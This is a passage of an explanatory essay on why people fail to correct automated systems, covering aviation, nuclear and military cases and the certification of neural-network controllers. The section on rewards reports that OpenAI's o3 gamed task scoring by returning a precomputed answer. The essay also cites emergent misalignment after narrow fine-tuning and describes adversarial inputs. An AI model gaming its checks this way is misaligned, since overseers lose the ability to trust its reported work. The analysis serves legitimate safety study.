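His success shows that pilots could survive the fault, but not that they would do so reliably. On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the manual include the effects of a false reading and an instruction to use the switches and leave them off. Four months later, on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 59 degrees above the right's. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose was already so heavy that they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact someone briefly moved the stabilizer electrically, which suggests that its power was back on. Five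 seconds later MCAS acted again. All 157 people on board died.

A federal appeals court attributed both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 5th Cir. 2026). That explanation fits the first crash better than the second, which happened after pilots had been warned and the crew had apparently identified the right switches.

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the company's regulator, the FAA, about MCAS. The charge did not address whether the design was safe. Boeing admitted responsibility, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge later if the company met certain conditions. Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the only individual prosecuted, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

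In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the terms. The department's next deal, in May 2025, required no guilty plea. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the main terms as a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million more for the victims' families, and $455 million for safety, quality and compliance. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor.

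O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but found he had no power to block it. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and declined to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Civil claims have continued separately, and in August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to one victim's family (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

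### Browns Ferry Unit 3

On 19 August 2006, both recirculation pumps stopped at Unit 3 of Browns Ferry, a nuclear plant in Alabama. These pumps drive water through the core of a boiling-water reactor. Losing them suddenly leaves the reactor with high power and low water flow, which can make its power unstable. Plant procedures required a shutdown, which the operators carried out manually.

The electronic controllers that set the pumps' speed had stopped responding. NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) attributes this to heavy traffic on the plant's computer network. The pump controllers shared the network with many other devices. One of these, which ran the equipment that purifies water on its way back to the reactor, failed at the same time.

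A device on such a network can broadcast a packet of data to all the others, which must each spend time reading it even if they don't need it. At 10 megabits a second, the network can carry nearly 15,000 of the smallest packets every second, which gives a controller 67 millionths of a second to read each one. A controller that needs longer falls behind and may lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers.

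The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, never established where the traffic came from. The purification controller may have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or the flood may have started elsewhere and disabled that controller too. The controller's supplier favoured the second explanation, which put less blame on its product. An attack over the internet looks unlikely, since The Register (2007) quoted the owner's spokesman saying that the network had no connection outside the plant.

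The NRC did not class any of the disabled devices as safety equipment, but their failure put the reactor into a potentially unstable state and, in the agency's judgement, unnecessarily challenged its safety systems. Isolation amplifiers could not have helped, because the fault spread between two control systems through a shared cable that nobody had treated as a hazard.

### Leveson on missing constraints

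Nancy Leveson, whose method analysts used on Darlington's shutdown software, thinks engineers pay too much attention to broken parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when people fail to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe. Enforcement depends on everyone from legislators and regulators to managers, engineers and operators. Each level sets constraints for the one below and needs reports on whether they are working. A controller also depends on a model of the process it controls. If that model is wrong, a controller with no broken parts can issue a dangerous command.

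Her account fits the four cases well, and in each of them it is possible to name a constraint that someone could have imposed in advance:

| Case | Missing constraint | Who could have imposed it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran | Restart before the gate shifts too far | The project office, from the Israeli data |
| Ariane 501 | Check reused code against the new trajectory | The project partners, by putting the trajectory in the specification |
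| 737 MAX | Stop one false reading from moving the tail repeatedly | Boeing, by making MCAS compare the two sensors |
| Browns Ferry | Keep network traffic from disabling the pumps | The plant's owner, by testing the controllers under heavy traffic |

Dhahran and Ariane 501 support her most strongly, because replacing every part with a new one would have changed nothing, except that a new Patriot computer would have restarted the clock. Broken parts played a larger role in the MAX crashes, since neither aircraft would have crashed when it did without a false sensor reading. But airliner designers expect sensors to fail occasionally, so a design that lets one bad sensor cause a crash lacks a constraint. Browns Ferry is the least certain case, because a broken device may have produced the traffic.

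The theory is hard to prove wrong, because after any accident someone can describe a rule that would have prevented it. It is more useful if it helps analysts find the missing rule beforehand. Dhahran is encouraging, because the evidence reached the right office two weeks before the failure and the calculation was simple. Ariane 501 is less encouraging, because its engineers examined the variable that later overflowed and decided that it was safe.

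### Perrow on inevitable accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better rules could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot make out at the time. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop the sequence. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they come from the system's structure. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity.

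Browns Ferry comes closest to his description. Water purification and pump speed have little to do with each other, but one flood of data on their shared network disabled both. The MAX partly fits. One bad sensor affected the stall warning, the speed and altitude displays and the stabilizer together, and the crews had minutes to work out the connection. But the second crash had the same cause as the first, so the interaction was no longer a surprise.

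Ariane 501 was very tightly coupled in flight, and its two units failed within 0.05 seconds of each other. But engineers had years before the launch to run a realistic test, which would have exposed the fault. Dhahran fits Perrow's theory worst, because the failure came from one growing error rather than an unexpected combination of faults, and the Army had two weeks to tell crews how long they could safely run the system. Perrow's theory explains why a system is hard to rescue during a failure better than it explains the mistakes that caused the failure.

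Showing that each accident was preventable does not refute him, however, because his claim concerns what happens over many years and many systems. Suppose that a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 10,000 reactor-years, which 400 reactors would accumulate in 25 years, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Almost any accident is inevitable in this sense if people run the risk for long enough. Perrow and his critics disagree about whether engineers can keep reducing the yearly risk. Airliners are evidence that they can, since fatal accidents per flight have fallen several-fold since the 1970s, while aircraft became far more dependent on software.

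In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac, Marais and Carroll raise a related objection, that Perrow is too pessimistic because he treats redundancy (spare copies of equipment) as the main engineering remedy and overlooks designs that directly reduce complexity or coupling. Ariane 501 supports both sides, since the spare unit was useless but switching off the alignment routine at lift-off would have saved the rocket. At Browns Ferry, the owner disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting the reactor.

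## Why do people in charge of automated systems fail to correct them?

Operators at Browns Ferry shut the reactor down by hand when its pumps stopped, and the captain who flew the faulty Lion Air 737 the day before it crashed cut power to the stabilizer and landed safely. Designers count on people to step in like this, but people often fail to notice that a machine has gone wrong, or they notice and choose the wrong remedy. They also sometimes override a machine that is working correctly.

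### The tasks that automation leaves

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced much of the problem to the way engineers divide work between operators and machines. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything he can, which leaves them the tasks he could not work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that watching an automated process is poor preparation for taking it over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings back and forth. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. Something is already wrong with the plant when he takes over, and he may have trouble telling whether a swing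 comes from that fault or from his own clumsy correction.

Operators' knowledge also fades. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time to do this.

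Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers ask operators to log readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen and can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

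Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies, and it concerns plants that ran on fixed rules. There is now some direct evidence of lost skill among people who work with a learned system, though it comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had adopted software for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures done without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

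### Three Mile Island

At 4:00:36 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor's cooling water, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core. Fission ended almost at once, but radioactive material in the fuel still produced about 6% as much heat as before.

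The relief valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which meant only that the valve was no longer receiving the electric power that opened it. The operators took it to mean that the valve had shut. Over the next two hours they had many chances to find out otherwise:

- **4:02** Pressure fell sharply, and two emergency pumps started automatically, injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
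- **4:05** An operator stopped one of these pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
- **4:06** The cooling water began to boil inside the reactor.
- **4:11** An alarm signalled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building.
- **4:20** Detectors counted more neutrons than normal, another sign of steam in the core.
- **5:14** Operators began switching off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking because they were pumping steam as well as water.
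- **6:22** Someone closed a second valve in the same pipe, and the leak stopped.

The operators cut the flow because they thought the system had too much water. They judged this from the level in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that keeps the cooling water under pressure. They had learned in training never to let the tank fill, because without the cushion they would have trouble controlling the pressure. Normally a rising level means more water in the system. That morning, steam forming in the core was pushing water out of the reactor and up into the tank, so the level rose even though the reactor was losing water.

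About 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute. The emergency pumps supplied roughly three times the average leak rate until 4:05, and less than a third of it afterward. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, writes that the operators at Three Mile Island "made incorrect decisions because they had incorrect information." This is largely true of the valve light and the pressurizer level. The panel had no gauge for the water in the core, and more than 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. But some of the information was correct. One procedure listed a drain pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and the pipe reached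 285°F. The crew discounted the reading because a leaky valve had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident.

The operators had more than two hours to act and a working valve they could close. Above all, they lacked understanding, because no one had trained them to recognise a leak that made the level rise. They also did not trust the automation too much, since a person intervened while the automatic pumps were doing the right thing.

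### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship's captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system recorded its radar data and the operators' use of their consoles. Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances here are in nautical miles, and times in GMT:

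| Time | Aegis data on the aircraft | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, sending a civilian identification code | Classed it as "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code linked with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
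| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire, though Rogers had planned to shoot at this distance |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported, soon afterwards, that it was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired |

Flight 655 climbed the whole way and never sent a military code. Fogarty's team had a good explanation for why the crew thought it had. The operator who queried aircraft for identification had selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas airport. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds, because he had to move it by hand. The weather that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have answered instead of the airliner.

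Nobody fully explained the reports of a descent. The petty officer who made most of them had a console that showed a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives evidence that doesn't fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have called out ranges, which were falling, and others might have mistaken them for altitudes.

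Rogers was directing the gun battle and did not read the air data himself. He relied on an officer beside him, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking them against the console in front of him. That officer testified that the data had meant nothing to him at the time because he was reacting to people he knew to be reliable. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude. A gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks.

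The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. Fogarty believed Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the Aegis data. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Crowe himself had told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

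Another American ship, the frigate Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. Her captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew identified it as a pilgrimage flight. The captain had an easier decision because the Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading straight for her, but the case shows that people could read the data correctly.

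The American military was investigating itself, so its conclusion that no one was culpable deserves some caution. The altitude figures are more reliable because they come from the tapes and agree with testimony from the Sides. The correct information was on board but did not reach the person with the firing key. He also had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a threat and deciding, and most of his attention was on the gunboats.

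### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base. Both men aboard died. Britain's Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent towards the airfield. Its path now matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.
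2. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew.
3. The battery sent an electronic request for identification, and the Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have had. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and the training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The British board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

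This crew had little time, and their training discouraged them from using what they had. They also had less information than usual. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

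The Register reported that on 2 April another Patriot unit killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a different kind of mistake. The computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the officers could intervene but did not understand what the order would do.

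In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. With so few real threats, even an accurate system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. The chance that any given alarm was real would be

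9 / (9 + 41) = 18%

A crew who trusted such a system when it labelled an aircraft hostile would usually be wrong, even though it classified 99.9% of friendly flights correctly. That figure is only an illustration, because nobody has published the actual error rate in this form, but it shows why training for a massive Soviet attack suited this war badly.

### Experiments on complacency and automation bias

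Accident reports cannot show how often people miss a machine's mistakes, because investigators write few reports about mistakes that someone caught. Psychologists have measured this in simulators. They call it "complacency" when people check a usually reliable machine too little, and "automation bias" when people follow a machine's output, or take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, despite other available evidence.

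In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers had to catch any engine fault that the automation missed. For some, the automation handled a constant share of the faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers caught about 33% of the missed faults when the automation's reliability was constant, compared with 82% when it varied. People with other work to do seem to stop checking a machine once its behaviour looks settled. Boredom can't be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the engines caught nearly all the missed faults.

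In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 80 students on a similar task, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. All the students had gauges that they knew were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

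These were students with little at stake, but airline pilots did not do much better. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to flag. Later, an electronic message falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments looked normal. Practically all the pilots who received it shut the engine down, although they had said beforehand that such a message alone would not be enough. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. Several men on the Vincennes likewise remembered the airliner being at about 7,800 feet when they fired, an altitude it reached only as it fell after the missiles hit.

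Adding a second person may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues found in 2000 that pairs of students missed events and followed bad advice about as often as individuals. This finding is relevant to the Vincennes, where four men believed the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached that belief independently.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants first answered on their own. Some then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase over-reliance.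 However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake.

Some of the most direct evidence on learned systems again comes from doctors. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases each, along with a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The study is small. Doctors reading a case on paper have more time than a missile crew, but these doctors still did not reliably catch the errors.

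### A time budget

To correct a machine, a person has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. All four steps must fit into the time before the damage is done:

t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ T

For the crew that shot down the Tornado, T was about 60 seconds. The times for the separate steps below are assumptions, but they show where the difficulty lies:

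| Step | Accept the computer's label | Ask headquarters through the other battery |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the symbol | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Diagnose | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Decide | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Act | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Total | 25 seconds | 70 seconds |

With these figures, the crew can accept the label with 35 seconds to spare, but the enquiry that might save the aircraft takes ten seconds too long. Under time pressure, people cut diagnosis because they can't skip noticing or acting. A commander who wants a real human check has to make diagnosis faster, for instance with a data link to headquarters, or make T longer.

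The officers on the Vincennes had time for the most useful check, which was to watch the airliner's altitude on the console. The airliner climbed 1,720 feet between 16 and 10 miles away, which took 56 seconds at its speed of about 6.4 miles a minute. The displayed altitude was therefore rising by about 300 feet every ten seconds. Rogers decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent reached him. Anyone who watched the altitude for ten of those seconds would have known that the report was wrong, but no procedure made this anyone's job.

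Three Mile Island shows the limits of the calculation. The operators had well over an hour before the top of the core was exposed, and diagnosis still took too long. They kept fitting new readings into the belief that the system had too much water, so extra minutes did little good until someone new looked at the problem or the crew ran out of other ideas. (Witnesses disagree about which of these led to the closing of the valve.)

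Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. A human supervisor is no substitute, because the sum on the left already exceeds T before the person has diagnosed anything.

### Crews and methods that did better

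People do sometimes recover from a machine's mistakes, even sudden ones. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of the Airbus A330's three air-data units began sending short bursts of false readings. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report of 2011, Airbus had programmed the flight computers to ignore a sudden jump in the angle of attack for 1.2 seconds and then accept new readings. One false reading arrived just as this interval ended, so the computers treated it as real and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

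The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on his sidestick straight away, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 650 feet before he regained control. Less than three minutes later it dived again and lost another 400 feet. The crew flew by hand despite a stream of false warnings and landed at Learmonth, a remote airfield, about 50 minutes after the first dive. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling, but nobody died.

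Sullivan and his crew had time as well as skill. They were seven miles up, each false command lasted only a moment, and after the second dive the computers fell back to a simpler mode without the protection that had misfired. The 737 MAX pilots faced repeated commands close to the ground. Altitude gave Sullivan time to use his training, but it does not save an aircraft by itself. The crew of Air France 447 lost control at a similar altitude about eight months later. Even with more time, Sullivan could not prevent the first dive or the injuries it caused, though he kept it from becoming a crash.

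People can also reject a machine's warning, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 with a satellite report of American missiles. Experimenters have had some success in making this more common. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The half who saw the aid make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Telling trainees that the aid could fail had less effect than letting them see it fail. For Patriot crews, the equivalent would be practice with friendly aircraft that the computer labels as missiles.

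Accountability can help too, depending on what people are accountable for. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students missed fewer events and followed less bad advice than students who were accountable for neither. The researchers' demand for justification made little difference among the airline pilots, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation made fewer errors.

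Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators run the process by hand for part of each shift. Volunteers in their simulator caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. They caught significantly more failures afterwards than volunteers who had left the task to the machine throughout. The method takes little time, but it works only for tasks that a person can still do, such as moving a reactor's control rods. No pilot could make the forty corrections a second that the X-29 needs.

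## What changes when the controller is learned instead of programmed?

People often fail to catch a machine's mistakes, so engineers try to establish before installation that it will make very few. With an ordinary program, they can read the code, compare it with the requirements and run tests. A neural network's behavior depends on its weights, so reading its code reveals almost nothing about what it will do. Engineers then have to rely on testing, which can't demonstrate failure rates as low as airliners and reactors require.

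### Requirements, code and tests

Aviation authorities such as the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, approve commercial airborne software mainly by the DO-178C standard, according to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023). The standard grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones, write code for those, and keep records so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to its requirement. This lets the reviewer find code with no requirement behind it, which may do something nobody intended.

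Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Suppose a rod controller contains the line "withdraw the rods if the error is large and the rods are free to move":

| Test | Error is large | Rods are free to move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Withdraw |
| 2 | No | Yes | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | Hold |

Test 1 alone runs the line, which is enough for level C. Level B requires both outcomes, so it needs test 2 as well. But those two tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the second condition. Level A requires engineers to show that each condition can change the result on its own, and test 3 does that. This requirement is called modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

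The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60880 (2006) covers software for the most important safety functions in nuclear plants, from specification to operation. It calls for modular design, a check on each phase of the work, and documents that an outsider can audit. Nuclear regulators take a similar view in *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2016), published by Sweden's regulator, SSM. They hold that an assessor must examine how the software was specified and designed as well as test the finished code. The expensive line-by-line inspection at Darlington applied the same idea.

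### Full coverage of a neural network

The code that runs a network is a short loop that repeats the same arithmetic for each layer, and almost any input executes all of it. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite a case where one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage.

The simplest possible learned rod controller has a single weight:

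rod speed = w × e

If training sets w to 2, the rods come out when the reactor needs more power. If it sets w to −2, the rods go in instead, and the controller drives the reactor away from its target. The code is identical in both cases, and one test covers all of it. A full-sized network has the same problem with thousands or millions of weights.

Stricter coverage measures don't make the method work. In one common type of network, each unit outputs zero when its sum is negative and passes the sum on otherwise, so every unit is a branch. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of branches. Other networks use a smooth curve and have no branches. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) therefore calls full coverage trivial for the smooth type and intractable for the branching type.

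Tracing also fails, because nobody can point to the weights that implement "never withdraw the rods above full power". Dmitriev and colleagues did find a way to satisfy DO-178C at level D, the lowest level that affects safety, by treating the trained network as a set of detailed requirements, which need not be verified at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes one level higher, to level C, with a network that reads airport signs. Of the 23 objectives it analyses, it meets 14 directly and four by testing the network model, and justifies the other five through the design of the surrounding system. A controller that could crash an airliner belongs at level A, and Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) say in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the standard methods are not enough above level C.

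### Conditions outside the training data

Distribution shift can turn a good controller into a dangerous one without changing a single weight. Suppose that in the simulator, a learned policy answers any temperature error with a rod movement that removes 80% of it. The real reactor's response changes as its fuel burns up. If a given movement now has k times the effect it had in the simulator, the error after each correction is

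new e = (1 − 0.8k) × e

With k = 1, a fifth of the error remains after each correction. With k = 2, the controller overshoots, but the error shrinks to 60% of its previous size. With k = 3, each correction makes the error 40% larger, and the temperature swings wider each time until the protection system trips the reactor.

A programmed rule with the same response would fail at the same point, but an engineer could read the rule and calculate beforehand that it tolerates any k below 2.5. A network may respond differently in every state, so it may have no single limit to calculate.

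Developers can vary the simulated reactor during training, which helps with the variations they think of, but they still can't say how much risk remains from the ones they miss. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, found no rigorous way to measure how much a simulation differs from reality and convert that difference into a figure for risk. They were writing about self-driving cars, which have had far more testing than learned reactor controllers.

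### Rewards that leave something out

The reward described earlier for a rod controller counts temperature error and rod movements, but not where in the core the heat comes from. Control rods enter a Westinghouse core from above, so leaving them partly inserted shifts power towards the bottom, where the fuel may overheat even while the average temperature stays on target. If the controller loses 100 points an hour for the extra rod movements needed to keep the power even, and 80 when it lets the power become lopsided, training will favour letting it become lopsided.

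Developers can add a penalty for uneven power once they have thought of it. A penalty they omit is another case of Leveson's missing constraint, but a training program searches for high scores, so it tends to find whatever the developers left out.

The problem persists in the most advanced AI systems. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to speed up a program, but instead it found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already calculated. A rod controller has far fewer ways to exploit its scoring than a model that can write code, but its developers also have to express everything they care about in a formula.

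### Inputs crafted to mislead

An attacker who can alter sensor signals slightly may be able to change a network's output a great deal. Take one unit that adds up 100 sensor readings, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1. Random noise of 0.02 on each reading mostly cancels out and typically moves the sum by

0.02 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.02

An attacker who knows the weights can push each reading in whichever direction raises the sum, which moves it by

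0.02 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.2

That is ten times as much, although no single reading has changed by more than before. In a rod controller, it could determine whether the rods are held still or pulled out. Random testing is very unlikely to find this pattern, because all 100 changes have to match it.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying networks by sampling random disturbances. They report that the method's estimates came within 1% of the exact answer on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. But they exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate's coverage, so a network with a valid certificate could still be easy to fool.

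Defences against adversarial attacks have a poor record even where researchers can experiment freely. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go-playing AI stronger than any human, and it won more than 97% of games by steering KataGo into positions it misjudged. Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood a newly trained attacker.

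### Change through retraining

Suppose engineers find that their rod controller overshoots when a feedwater pump stops. They add examples of this to the training data and retrain. The new policy handles the pump stoppage well but reacts late to a turbine shutdown, which the old policy handled in every test. Engineers can often isolate a change in an ordinary program, as the developers of Darlington's redesigned software did. But retraining can alter every weight, and any weight may affect the response to any situation.

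Fixes to ordinary software carry a similar danger. Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without a failure. Zhao and colleagues note that updates also undermine the usual statistics, which assume that the failure rate stays constant.

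Retraining a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. On a selection of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Nobody has shown an equivalent effect in a plant controller, but it would be rash to assume that a narrow correction has only narrow effects.

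Statisticians are looking for ways to carry evidence over from one version to the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes recent work that does this by assuming the change was an improvement, but it is uncertain whether retraining a network has improved it. If the weights are frozen, the version in service is at least the one the developers tested.

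### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it has to act, independently of the other times. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. The chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the true probability is below p, testers need so many demands that a system as bad as p would have had only a 1% chance of passing them all:

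(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

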